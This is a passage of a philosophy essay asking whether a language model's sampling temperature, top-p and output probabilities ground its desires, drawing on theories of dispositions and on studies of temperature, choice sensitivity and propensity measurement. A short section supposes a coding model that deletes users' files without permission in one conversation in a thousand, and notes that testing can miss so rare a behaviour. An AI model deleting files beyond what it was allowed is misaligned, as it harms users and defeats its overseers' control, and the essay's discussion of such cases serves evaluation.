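The pill, however, works by changing what happens in Janet's brain. When a model answers in one word, the temperature is applied after the network has finished its calculation, so it changes nothing in the network. The sampler is then more like a careless waiter who sometimes writes down "pear" when Janet orders a mango. Replacing him with a more careful waiter would change what she gets without changing what she wants.

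A defender of the drug comparison can answer that Janet has thoughts and feelings, and does many things that don't involve the waiter. But everything a language model writes passes through the sampler, including its plans and its statements about what it would like. If desiring something is just being disposed to act in certain ways, and a higher temperature alters all of the model's dispositions to act, it is hard to say which desire could have stayed the same.

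This position is consistent, but it makes desires very changeable. Li and colleagues describe a method for writing code that uses a higher temperature for difficult tokens, such as the start of a function, and a lower one where the model is more confident. A model run this way would change its desires several times in a few lines of code, even though it was working on the same program.

### Masks

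One could also hold that desires are dispositions while accepting that output probabilities do not ground them. On this view, the model has a steady disposition that the settings can mask but not change, as packing keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

Top-p fits this comparison well because cutting "table" from the draw leaves its logit unchanged, and the answer returns as soon as the engineer removes the filter. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen think a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, not simply when struck. They could likewise deny that the filtered model has a hidden disposition to answer "table" and say it is disposed to do so only when asked without the filter.

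Temperature is harder to treat as a mask, because no setting clearly corresponds to a glass without packing. If the random draw is the mask, greedy decoding removes it and reveals that the model was disposed to answer "poem" all along. But a mask only prevents things from happening, so it can't explain why the model answers "summary" about one time in four at T = 1. Perhaps the random draw is what philosophers call a mimicker, and makes the model seem disposed to answer "summary" when it isn't. In David Lewis's example of a mimicker, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish isn't fragile, but this person makes it behave as if it were.

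We could equally say that greedy decoding hides a weaker but real leaning towards "summary". The network computes the same logits in both cases, so it gives us no reason to prefer either description.

The comparison with packing also works best if the sampler is outside the system that has the desire. Philosophers disagree about whether something can interfere with its own dispositions from within. Choi imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and a built-in property that would remove this microstructure if anything struck the object, and denies that the object is fragile. Ashwell argued in 2010 that anyone who accepts outside interferers of this kind should accept built-in ones too. If Ashwell is right, the sampler could be part of the system that has the desire and still mask it.

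### Blurring a desire that stays the same

Raising the temperature may instead make a model less consistent in pursuing what it wants, without changing its values. It would lower choice sensitivity, as a distracting memory task does in people. If so, we don't need to find a setting at which the desire shows perfectly.

A medical experiment makes it plausible that a model's beliefs can survive a change of temperature. *Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy by a Leading Language Model* reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was repeatedly given the same emergency cases at five temperatures. When the cases included the findings of a physical examination, GPT-4o's leading diagnosis was always correct at temperature 0 and correct 89.4 per cent of the time at 1. The average number of different diagnoses it suggested rose from 4.5 to 26.25. It seems more natural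 to say that the higher temperature made GPT-4o less reliable in using what it had learned about medicine than that it changed GPT-4o's medical beliefs. A desire might survive in the same way.

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) develops a way to measure this kind of reliability separately from beliefs and values. The method draws on philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between commitment and performance. For example, most people are committed to the laws of arithmetic, and sometimes adding wrongly doesn't mean they have rejected those laws.

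### Helzner's experiments

Helzner tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against the standard of subjective expected utility. An agent that meets this standard assigns a probability and a value to each possible result, then picks the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Helzner's measure of choice sensitivity, α, shows how closely the agent's choices follow the ranking of options by this average.

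*What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed, and Why It Did Not Travel* (Helzner, 2026) describes the first task. The model read about two, three or four insurance claims, wrote a short assessment of each, then read its assessments and chose one claim to forward for investigation. One problem had four claims: a sports injury with matching documents, hail damage that weather data confirmed, water damage with photographs that didn't fit the story, and a $60,000 theft from a business with no sign of forced entry and cameras that weren't working. At temperature 0, GPT-4o chose the theft every time.

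Helzner made 100 such problems from a pool of 30 claims and presented each in three orders, to check that the model was responding to the claims and not to their positions. This gave 300 choices at each of five temperatures. The temperatures ran from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude, the highest Anthropic allowed.

Helzner converted the assessments into lists of numbers and fitted a statistical model to the choices to estimate α, what the language model believed about each claim, and how much it valued each possible result. The possible results were that neither, one or both of two investigators would agree that the claim deserved investigation. This method did not require anyone to say which claims should be forwarded.

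A second task used gambles in the style of Daniel Ellsberg, in which a ball drawn from an urn pays between $0 and $3 and the contents of some urns are partly unknown. The slopes in the table give the change in α for each unit of temperature:

| Model and task | Slope | 90 per cent interval | Probability that the slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
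| GPT-4o, gambles | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gambles | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

These figures correct Helzner's earlier reports, which gave insurance slopes of about −31 for GPT-4o (−66 to −8) and −3.6 for Claude (−54 to 39). Every slope in those reports was too large by a factor of 1.25 because two formulas didn't match.

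GPT-4o's sensitivity fell as the temperature rose, although not smoothly. On the insurance task there was only about a 12 per cent probability that it fell at every step, mainly because the estimates at 0.3 and 0.7 were close. Claude's estimates on that task went up and down, starting at 71 at temperature 0 and then moving to 53, 73, 71 and 55.

Temperature may still have affected Claude. Helzner calculates that the insurance study could reliably have detected only a slope of about −36 or steeper, which would roughly halve Claude's sensitivity between temperatures 0 and 1. The study could easily have missed a slope like GPT-4o's. The two models also differ less when compared over the same temperatures. Helzner's *2×2 Factorial Synthesis* (2026) recalculates GPT-4o's slopes without the results at temperature 1.5. On the gambles, the probability that its slope is negative drops to 0.77, the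 same as Claude's.

Helzner also didn't plan in advance to compare both models on both tasks. The first studies tested GPT-4o on the insurance claims and Claude on the gambles. When Claude showed no clear decline, Helzner ran the two missing combinations to find out whether the model or the task was responsible.

GPT-4o's results are what we would expect if a higher temperature makes choices follow a desire less consistently, but they don't show that the desire stayed the same. Helzner estimated beliefs and values afresh at each temperature, and the choices were compatible with a wide range of estimates, so the values could have shifted undetected. Helzner also fixed the value of the worst result at 0 and the best at 1. If a higher temperature had made every result matter half as much to GPT-4o, the estimate of α would have halved and the estimated values would have stayed the same. The experiments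 on rats and dopamine had the same problem.

GPT-4o both assessed the claims and chose among them at temperature 1.5, and Helzner notes that the decline could have come from the assessments, the choices or both. An experimenter could separate the two effects by having the model write all the assessments at one temperature and varying the temperature only for the choices.

In a further experiment (*Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, 2026), GPT-4o received the same problems and assessments with an explicit instruction to maximise expected utility. Its estimated sensitivity did not rise, and was lower at most temperatures, though the evidence was not conclusive. We might expect a reminder to help if GPT-4o's inconsistent choices were lapses from a standard it already accepted, but a reminder could not stop the sampler from drawing at random.

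Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gives a stronger reason to doubt that temperature is only a blur. In perception studies, experimenters can use rewards to make people readier to report a faint signal without making them better at detecting it. Cacioli tested whether temperature similarly changes only a language model's overall readiness to commit to an answer to a factual question, and not how well the probabilities of its answers separate right ones from wrong ones. In 168,000 trials with three small open models, temperature changed both, in part because it changed the answers themselves. One model's accuracy fell from 59.2 per cent at a temperature of 0.1 to 33.6 per cent at 2.0. Changing the temperature can therefore do more than blur a model's output, because the model may produce a different text and then continue from that.

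### Grounding desires in the logits

Temperature doesn't change the logits the network computes for a given text. Someone could therefore accept the argument's conclusion about probabilities but say that what the model wants depends on its logits instead. "Poem" has the highest logit whatever the temperature, so the model would always prefer to write a poem, and only how reliably its answers reflected that preference would vary.

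Desires are for outcomes, and several tokens can express the same outcome. Suppose a user asks the model whether it would like to write a poem. At a temperature of 1, it has three possible single-token answers: "Yes" and "Sure", each with a probability of 0.30, and "No", with a probability of 0.40.

| Temperature | "Yes" or "Sure" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| very high | nearly 2/3 | nearly 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
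| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 1 |

Changing the temperature to T has the same effect as raising each of the original probabilities to the power 1/T and scaling the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 this means squaring them. The two ways of agreeing get 0.09 each, or 0.18 together, against 0.16 for "No". At T = 0.25 the fourth powers give 0.0162 for agreeing and 0.0256 for refusing. The order of the outcomes flips where:

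`2 × 0.30^(1/T) = 0.40^(1/T)`, so `T = ln(4/3) / ln 2 ≈ 0.415`

"No" is the most likely single token at every temperature. If the ranking of tokens by probability determines what the model wants, then it doesn't want to write a poem, even at T = 1, where it agrees to write one in most conversations. That conclusion would also depend on an incidental choice of words. If the network had put all 0.60 on "Yes" instead of splitting it with "Sure", "Yes" would have been the top token and the model would have counted as wanting to write a poem.

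Changing top-p can also reverse the outcome at a fixed temperature. At T = 1 with top-p at 0.65, "No" and one of the two agreeing tokens together reach 0.70, so the sampler drops the other agreeing token. Refusing now has a probability of 0.57 and agreeing 0.43. At a top-p of 0.35, "No" alone meets the threshold, so the model can't agree at all.

Using logits was meant to avoid dependence on the temperature. That dependence returns if a defender of the logits ranks the outcomes instead, by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each one.

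The network may instead have a single disposition that produces different behavior at different temperatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an electron's charge, which disposes the electron to experience different forces at different distances from another charge. Changing the temperature wouldn't change a disposition like this, just as moving an electron doesn't change its charge. In the network example, though, the disposition would include mostly agreeing to write a poem above a temperature of 0.415 and mostly refusing below it. It is hard to see how that could amount to wanting one outcome and not the other.

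### Longer answers and written reasoning

In longer answers, temperature can change which complete answer is the most likely. Suppose the model can say "Poem", with a probability of 0.40, or begin with "A", with a probability of 0.60. After "A", it is equally likely to write "summary", "table" or "list". At T = 1, "Poem" is the most likely complete answer, because each of the other three has a probability of 0.20. At T = 0.25, the probability of starting with "A" rises to 0.835, so "Poem" falls to 0.165 and each of the others rises to 0.278. "Poem" is now the least likely answer because the other three begin with the same word.

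*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) shows that low temperatures favour tokens with many possible continuations, even if each is unlikely, over tokens with a few likely ones. Raising the probabilities of complete answers to a power has the opposite effect. In the example, raising them to the fourth power would increase the probability of "Poem" to 0.84. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the two methods differ because temperature rescales the probabilities separately at every step, by an amount that depends on the text so far. Raising the probabilities of complete answers to a power would keep the answers in the same order of probability, but it wouldn't help with "Yes", "Sure" and "No", which are already complete answers.

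These effects add up over a long text, so a temperature change that makes little difference to any single token can greatly change how often the model writes its favoured text. Suppose an answer contains twenty points at which the network gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The sampler draws the favoured token at all twenty points about 12 per cent of the time at T = 1, 78 per cent at T = 0.5, and 0.3 per cent at T = 2.

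For a reasoning model, the early tokens can also affect what it considers. Suppose the user needs the table by noon, and there is a 0.3 chance that the model's reasoning mentions this. If it does, the model nearly always picks the table. If a single token decides whether the deadline comes up, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 reduces that chance from 30 per cent to about 3 per cent. With top-p at 0.65, the deadline never comes up, even though the sampler has not removed "table" from the options for the final answer.

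This makes the comparison with a drug more convincing. The temperature now affects what the network reads, and so the logits for its final answer. A person who stopped noticing deadlines after taking a pill would make different choices, perhaps for different reasons, but might still want to be helpful, or want whatever else had made the deadlines matter. The temperature could likewise change which task the model wants to do without changing a more basic desire, if the model has one.

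### Is one temperature the right one?

If we choose one temperature as the setting that counts, we can add the probabilities of "Yes" and "Sure" to get a definite probability that the model will agree. The model's desires would be grounded in its output probabilities at that temperature, even when it runs at another. This rejects the premise that changing the temperature would change those desires.

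One candidate is T = 1, the temperature at which developers score a network's probabilities when they first train it on existing text. This training pushes the probability of each wording towards its frequency in similar contexts. If 60 per cent of the replies to such a question were acceptances, a well-trained network would give acceptance a total probability of about 0.60, however many ways there were to phrase it. At lower temperatures the total no longer estimates this frequency, because lowering the temperature tends to shift probability from an outcome with many wordings to an outcome with one common wording.

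That is a good reason to treat T = 1 as special for prediction, but a prediction is not a desire. The 0.60 might reflect only how often people in the training text accept invitations to write poems. Reinforcement learning is more closely connected to the model's own behaviour, but developers could sample its training answers at a temperature other than 1.

The temperature at which a company runs the model is another candidate, and Choi's account of fragility offers some support for it. Choi holds that a fragile thing is one that would break if struck under ordinary conditions, meaning those that people with the concept of fragility regard as ordinary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi would say that a packed glass was not fragile if packing were so common that it counted as ordinary. Similarly, a product's fixed temperature could be part of the ordinary conditions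 for its desires.

Two companies can run the same open network at different temperatures. At T = 1, the model agrees to write a poem 60 per cent of the time, and at T = 0.3 it refuses 57 per cent of the time. If desires belong to products, the two products might want different things. If they belong to the network, the proposal that such tendencies amount to wanting implies that the same network both wants to write a poem and wants not to.

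We could also consider many temperatures instead of choosing one. On Manley and Wasserman's account, something is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the possible cases, which could include different temperatures. But the Encyclopedia objects that it is extremely difficult to say how much weight each case should get. In the example, agreeing is the more likely outcome at 79 per cent of the temperatures between 0 and 2, but at only 58 per cent of those between 0 and 1.

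The choice of temperature matters less when one outcome has a more secure lead. If "Yes" and "Sure" each had a probability of 0.40 at T = 1 and "No" had 0.20, agreeing would be the more likely outcome at every temperature, and its probability would never fall below two-thirds. People who disagreed about the right temperature could then still accept that the model was more likely to agree.

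## How likely must a behaviour be before it counts as wanted?

If a model is more likely than not to agree to write a poem, it is still unclear whether that probability is high enough to count as wanting to write one, or whether a lower one would do. Philosophers have proposed several standards for how often a thing must behave in a certain way to be disposed to do so. If desires are dispositions to act, one of these standards might also provide a threshold for wanting.

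### A suitable proportion of cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman argue in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) that no single "if" sentence can capture a disposition. They imagine a concrete block that would break only if it fell onto a particular corner at the right angle and with the right force. It is true that the block would break if it fell in that way, but the block isn't fragile. They therefore require the object to respond in a suitable proportion of cases, where each case is a specific way for the stimulus to come about. The proportion need not be a majority. Their example is Fred, who is disposed to become violent in the evening even though he does so only about one evening in three. By that standard, a model that answers "poem" two times in three easily counts as disposed to give that answer.

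The philosopher Barbara Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, asks how specific the cases have to be. Suppose a plate has a 99 per cent chance of breaking however someone drops it. As with the loaded die, it is then never true that the plate would break, so the proportion of cases in which it would break is zero, even though the plate is obviously fragile. Vetter proposes making each case specific enough to include everything that happens, even the outcomes of chance events. The plate then breaks in 99 per cent of the cases.

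A language model at T = 1 is like this plate, but with lower odds. If each case includes the random draw, the model answers "poem" in about two-thirds of them. Vetter's change therefore lets an output probability count as a proportion of cases. Manley and Wasserman had suggested saying "would probably break" instead. Vetter objects that this requires two thresholds, one for the probability of breaking and one for the share of cases. On one reading, it also turns a disposition to break into a disposition to have a high chance of breaking.

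Vetter also doubts that "suitable" sets any threshold. A fragile glass might break in 70 per cent of the cases in which someone drops it. But if fragility is a disposition to break in any situation, we must also count the cases in which the glass stands in a cupboard, and it may break in under 1 per cent of the total. Since the suitable proportion could be almost anything, Vetter asks what it is supposed to be suitable for. This is a serious problem for a theory of desire, because if we choose the proportion to match our judgements about what a model wants, we have to know what it wants before we can apply the test.

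### A cut-off set by context

Vetter, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, defines a disposition by its manifestation alone. A fragile thing is one that can break easily, and we can picture how easily as the proportion of cases in which it breaks when its make-up stays fixed and its surroundings vary as much as possible. Some words, such as "fragile", require a minimum degree of ease, so a steel bridge that can break, but not easily, isn't fragile. It is still breakable, because that word has no minimum and a single collapse is enough to prove it applies. Where there is a minimum, it depends on context. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, points out that what counts as fragile in aeronautics may not count as fragile in ordinary life.

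A behaviour must be more than possible to count as wanted. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model can give any answer unless a filter such as top-p removes some tokens. If possibility were enough, just as a glass is breakable if it can break, the model would want to give every answer, and so want both to write the poem and to refuse.

Wanting would therefore need a minimum degree of disposition, but it seems odd for context to set that minimum. Whether Janet wants a mango shouldn't depend on who is talking about her. A defender of Vetter's view can reply that only the use of the word "wants" varies, while the degree of Janet's disposition stays the same, just as a man of fixed height can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. The reply is fair, but it works only if the degree of the disposition measures how much Janet wants the mango.

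For Vetter, how strongly someone is disposed to do something depends on more than how often they do it. Suppose Ann gets angry whenever someone shouts at her and never otherwise. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, stare at her or ask her to wait, or when she doesn't get the dessert she wanted. Even if they get angry about equally often, Vetter considers Betty more irascible because a greater variety of situations make her angry. Similarly, a model that picks the poem in many languages and from many lists would be more disposed to pick it than a model that does so only in reply to one question. This seems right, but a single output probability can't show how wide a variety of situations lead a model to pick the poem.

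### Low rates that stand out

Michael Fara's account of dispositions (2005) relies on sentences such as "John smokes when he is nervous", which can be true even if John sometimes gets nervous and doesn't smoke. Some sentences of this kind are true even when most cases don't fit them. "Lions have manes" is true, although fewer than half of lions have one. One explanation is that manes are much more common among lions than among other animals.

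If desires worked this way, a low rate could be enough if it was distinctive. Suppose a model mentions otters in 2 per cent of its answers, while other models do so in 0.01 per cent. Mentioning otters would then be characteristic of this model, even though it does so rarely. But if every model picked the poem two times in three, picking it would not be characteristic of any of them.

That second result is a problem, because desires don't have to be distinctive. Nearly everyone wants to avoid pain, and each person's desire is no less real because other people share it. Comparing people with stones instead of with each other would make this desire stand out, but the same comparison would make everything a language model wrote stand out too.

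### Wanting to some degree

We could also stop looking for a threshold. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), Henry Shevlin suggests that states can be more or less like beliefs in several respects, including how they respond to evidence and how much feeling they involve. People with Capgras delusion, for example, are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't fit this conviction into the rest of what they think. The philosopher Andy Egan thinks such delusions may be halfway between belief and imagination. Shevlin thinks language models may likewise have states that are partly like beliefs and desires. If so, the question "Does the model want to write a poem?" may have no yes-or-no answer.

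This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it doesn't make the output probability a measure of wanting. A model that picks the poem three times in ten isn't three-tenths of the way to wanting to write one. Janet can have an ordinary desire for a mango even if mangoes are so expensive that she seldom buys one.

### Which output has to be likely?

A threshold has to apply to an output under some description, such as its exact wording. Suppose a model writes a 200-token text in which each token had a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it. The probability of that exact text is 0.8^200, or about 4 in 10^20. Even a threshold of one in a million would imply that the model did not want to write this text, or almost any other long text it produces.

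Only kinds of output, such as "a poem", are probable enough to pass a reasonable threshold. But every text belongs to many kinds. Suppose 66.5 per cent of a model's outputs are poems, 40 per cent of those poems are about the sea, and 10 per cent of the sea poems are sonnets. The probability of a poem is then 0.665, of a sea poem 0.266, and of a sonnet about the sea 0.027. With a threshold of 0.5, only writing a poem counts as wanted, while lowering the threshold to 0.25 adds writing a sea poem but still excludes writing a sonnet about the sea. We can't tell from these probabilities which description, if any, matches something the model wants.

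Broader kinds of behaviour are also never less likely than the narrower kinds they include. So if the probability of "a poem" passes the threshold, the probability of "a poem or a string of insults" does too. But Janet can want a mango without wanting "a mango or a bee sting". The same problem arises if we drop the threshold and treat the probability as a degree of wanting. Accounts based on distinctive behaviour do better here, because broadening a kind of behaviour can make it less distinctive.

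### More options, lower rates

Suppose a user lets a model choose between writing a poem and a summary, and the model leans equally towards both, so each has a probability of 0.5. If the user adds a table as a third option and the model leans towards it just as much, each probability falls to about 0.33. If a behaviour counts as wanted only when its probability is at least 0.4, the model wanted to write a poem until the user mentioned the table, even though its leaning towards the poem hadn't changed.

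We could instead compare each probability with an equal share, which is a half for two options and a third for three. The poem gets exactly its equal share in both cases, so the verdict no longer changes. But this requires a way to count options. If the user lists a sonnet, a haiku and a summary, that could be three options or two, since a sonnet and a haiku are both poems.

An example in Wildman's *Potential problems?* shows that differences in opportunity can also distort proportions. An ordinary king cobra kills 50 per cent of the people it bites and a cobra with machine parts kills 45 per cent, so the ordinary cobra is more venomous to humans. But the part-machine cobra kills people in a larger proportion of the possible worlds in which it exists. It can exist only where humans have built its parts, whereas the ordinary cobra also exists in many worlds without humans to kill.

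In *Replies*, Vetter answers that we can restrict the count to worlds that meet the preconditions for killing people, and that proportions were meant only as a formal model of degrees. A similar restriction would help with language models. A model offered two tasks will pick its favourite more often than an identical model offered ten, so we should compare models on the same lists of tasks. But the probability we would compare with a threshold still changes from list to list.

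### Treasured, trivial and dreaded options

As with Janet's two fruits, a choice between two options doesn't show how much the model wants either of them, because only the difference in value matters in the logit model. Suppose choice sensitivity is 1 and doing neither task has a value of 0:

| Value of task A | Value of task B | Chance of A, if it must pick one | Chance of "neither", if allowed |
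|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.525 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.32 |
| −5 | −5.1 | 0.525 | 0.99 |

The forced-choice probability is 0.525 in all three rows, so any threshold gives the same result for each, even though the model would almost always avoid both tasks in the last row if it could. Treating 0.525 as a degree of wanting has the same problem. Allowing the answer "neither" distinguishes the three cases, but only because we can then compare several probabilities. This also assumes that the logit model fits.

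### Likely but unwanted, wanted but unlikely

Many people say "um" several times a minute without wanting to. Similarly, a model might begin nine in ten answers with "Certainly", but this would be poor evidence that it wanted to use the word. Distinctive behaviour isn't good evidence of wanting either, because verbal tics are often very distinctive.

A deliberate habit can also mislead us. Shevlin gives the example of a colleague who regularly buys lottery tickets. We would normally say the colleague wants to win, but they may only be keeping a promise to a dead relative.

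Conversely, a strong desire may never lead to action. A surgeon may badly want to sit down during an eight-hour operation but stay standing because she wants even more for the patient to live. If she values sitting at 50 and standing at 60, and her choice sensitivity is 1, she will sit down about once in 22,000 such choices. Vetter's method of varying the circumstances can reveal this desire, since the surgeon sits down as soon as there is no patient. It works less well for a former smoker who still wants a cigarette in many situations but in each of them wants more to stay healthy.

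A weak desire can also produce a strong tendency. Suppose Janet slightly prefers blue pens, so that one is worth 0.1 more to her than a black pen. If her choice sensitivity is 50, she will take the blue pen more than 99 per cent of the time when nothing else is at stake. Yet she would give up the blue pen for almost anything else she wanted.

A weak desire counts for little against other desires, while a weak tendency is a disposition to do something with low probability. The surgeon strongly wants to sit down but is unlikely to do so during operations, and Janet usually picks blue pens even though her desire for them is weak. So if a model answers "table" 9 per cent of the time, we can't conclude that it slightly wants to fill in a table. It might have no such desire, or a strong one that another desire usually outweighs.

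Graded views can accommodate these cases if the degree depends on how closely a state resembles a desire in other respects, such as how it combines with beliefs. But then the degree depends mostly on those respects, and less on how likely the behaviour is.

### One conversation in a thousand

A behaviour can matter even if it is too rare to count as wanted under any plausible threshold. Suppose a coding model deletes files without permission in one conversation in a thousand. Over a million conversations, users will lose files about a thousand times, whether or not the model wanted to delete them.

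Such a behaviour can also be hard to detect in advance. If an evaluator runs a thousand independent test conversations, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the model deletes nothing in any of them. With three thousand conversations, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

For safety, the relevant standard is often closer to "breakable" than to "fragile". Vetter notes that a disease counts as transmissible if one person has caught it from another, however rarely that happens. A developer likewise has reason to act on a single confirmed deletion.

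Desires still help us predict behaviour when circumstances change. If the surgeon lost her reason for standing and valued both options equally, her chance of sitting down would rise from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 2. A model with an outweighed desire could change just as sharply, and testers could not predict the change from the behaviour's low rate in testing.

### How AI evaluators measure propensities

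AI researchers use "propensity" more loosely than philosophers of probability do, to mean any systematic tendency in a model's behaviour, such as a bias or a personality-like trait. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that the usual measure, the rate of biased or toxic answers, depends too much on the mix of situations in a test. They instead adapt a method from educational testing to estimate a model's hidden level of each trait.

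In an ordinary test, more ability always improves a person's chance of answering correctly. With a trait such as risk aversion, both too little and too much can cause mistakes. One of their examples offers $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, or a 1 per cent chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the certain $10, while a reckless one goes for the $500. Each question therefore has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and the chance of a correct answer is:

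`P(correct) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))`

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), a controls how sharply the chance falls near the limits, and A scales the highest chance to 1. The first σ is small when θ is far below the lower limit, and the second is small when θ is far above the upper one. The limits for the gambling question are −3 and 1, so a model with a θ of −1, midway between them, is certain to answer correctly. If the slope is 1 before Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adjust it for the width of the interval, the chance falls to about 0.54 at a θ of 1 and 0.17 at a θ of 2.

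Another of their examples, in which a model has to choose the pot with more money, shows why varying the stakes is useful. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red could lead to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference would. The estimate of θ therefore reflects how much it takes to outweigh the bias, which is closer to the strength of a desire than a raw rate is. But a tic unaffected by the stakes would also produce an extreme θ.

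Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models on four traits, with about 250 questions for each:

- a preference for red over blue
- risk aversion
- extraversion
- ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to pronounce on things one doesn't know

GPT-4.1 judged the limits for each question. The models answered both without special instructions and with instructions that pushed them towards levels from −3 to +3. For most combinations of model and trait, the estimated θ followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9, though there were exceptions, such as 0.12 for one model on extraversion. Since a few sentences of instructions could usually move θ a long way, θ seems to describe a model under particular instructions more than the network alone.

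They then tested whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, they trained one predictor on ratings of the abilities each question required and another on those ratings plus the limits for all four traits. For models instructed to be neutral about answering beyond their knowledge, adding the limits raised the average prediction score from 0.673 to 0.693, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On six existing tests not designed around these traits, propensity ratings improved predictions by 0.019 when the predictor had not seen the test before, and by a negligible 0.0015 when it had trained on questions from the same tests. These gains are small, and they are indirect evidence about θ because the predictors used ratings of the questions, not the models' estimated traits.

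*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides materials for 28 propensities, grouped under survival, needs, personality, influence and values. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 multiple-choice questions and recorded the range of trait levels at which a model should still answer each one correctly. GPT-5.1 then judged the range for each question without seeing GPT-4o's. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2 per cent. Among the traits with the most questions, exact agreement varied from 62.1 per cent for cooperativeness to 6.2 per cent for psychopathy.

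This checks only whether the ratings are consistent, since there are no independently correct ranges to compare them with. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the questions to score any AI system. Some of the traits sound very much like desires. The battery includes both a need for power, a tendency to seek personal control or impact, and valuing power, a tendency to treat status and control as desirable. Psychologists distinguish the two in people, but Romero and colleagues say nobody has yet shown whether the distinction holds for AI systems.

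## What besides probability could turn a tendency into a wanting?

A verbal tic and a desire can make a model produce the same words equally often, so something other than frequency must distinguish them. Five conditions come up repeatedly in philosophy, biology and AI research: the system's behaviour depends on what it believes, it reaches the same outcome by many routes, it compensates for chance setbacks, it makes consistent trade-offs between outcomes, and an inner state explains the whole pattern.

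Three devices are useful for testing these conditions. A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A loaded die lands on six 30 per cent of the time. A chess program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and picks at random among the moves that score almost as well as the best. Hardly anyone thinks the die or the thermostat literally wants anything, so a good set of conditions should exclude both, but the chess program is harder to classify.

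### Dependence on belief

Stalnaker's definition links desire to belief, which gives us a test. If a system wants an outcome and its information about how to reach it changes, its behaviour should change so that it still reaches the outcome.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents similarly, as systems that would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and going left 30 per cent. If the cheese moves to the left nine times in ten and the mouse learns this, it should start going left. The test is whether the mouse changes where it tries to go, even though it will still miss the cheese 30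 per cent of the time.

Psychologists use a related test on animals. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then deliver the food whether or not it presses. The animal presses less, which suggests that it had been pressing because pressing produced food.

The loaded die fails this test, since it would land on six just as often if its owner started paying out on ones. The thermostat fails too. Kenton and colleagues point out that an existing thermostat would not adapt if somebody altered the heater to cool the room. They add that designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. But that seems to be a fact about the designers, and *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*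 warns against attributing to a part a goal that belongs only to a larger whole.

The chess program passes the test when a change is one it can represent, such as an unexpected bishop move. But if the players agreed that whoever got checkmated would win, the program would keep protecting its king until a programmer changed its scoring.

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, say that a model intends an outcome if it changes its response when told that the outcome will happen anyway. For example, a model tells a user who is having a heart attack to call an ambulance, then suggests aspirin once the user says that an ambulance is coming. A model that answered at random would often change its response too, so Ward and colleagues measure how consistently a model adapts.

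In the example of the three tasks, a model at T = 1 gives different answers to two identical questions 49 per cent of the time, so a single change of answer shows very little. But on the faulty form that swaps "poem" and "table", a model that leans towards writing a poem should answer "table" with a probability of about 0.665 instead of 0.090, and a few dozen repeats would be enough to detect the difference.

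Some experiments with rats look like a counterexample but aren't, because the experimenters changed the rats' hunger without changing what the rats had learned about the food. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that rats that learned to press a lever while hungry don't immediately press less when they are no longer hungry, but do so only after eating the food in their new state. Their pressing before they eat it therefore doesn't test whether they had been pressing for food.

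That reply doesn't help with desires that no action could serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of wanting never to have been born and wanting pi to be a rational number. Learning more about how to get what they want wouldn't change what such people do, because there is no way to get it. Defenders of action-based theories can say that these are wishes rather than desires, which is plausible for pi but less so for someone who bitterly regrets being alive.

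### Many routes to one outcome

A system can also show that it is pursuing an outcome by reaching it in different ways in different situations. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This may get it food, but a single rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers everything it does. A fox, by contrast, stalks rabbits, digs for worms and raids dustbins, and these movements have little in common except that they tend to get it food.

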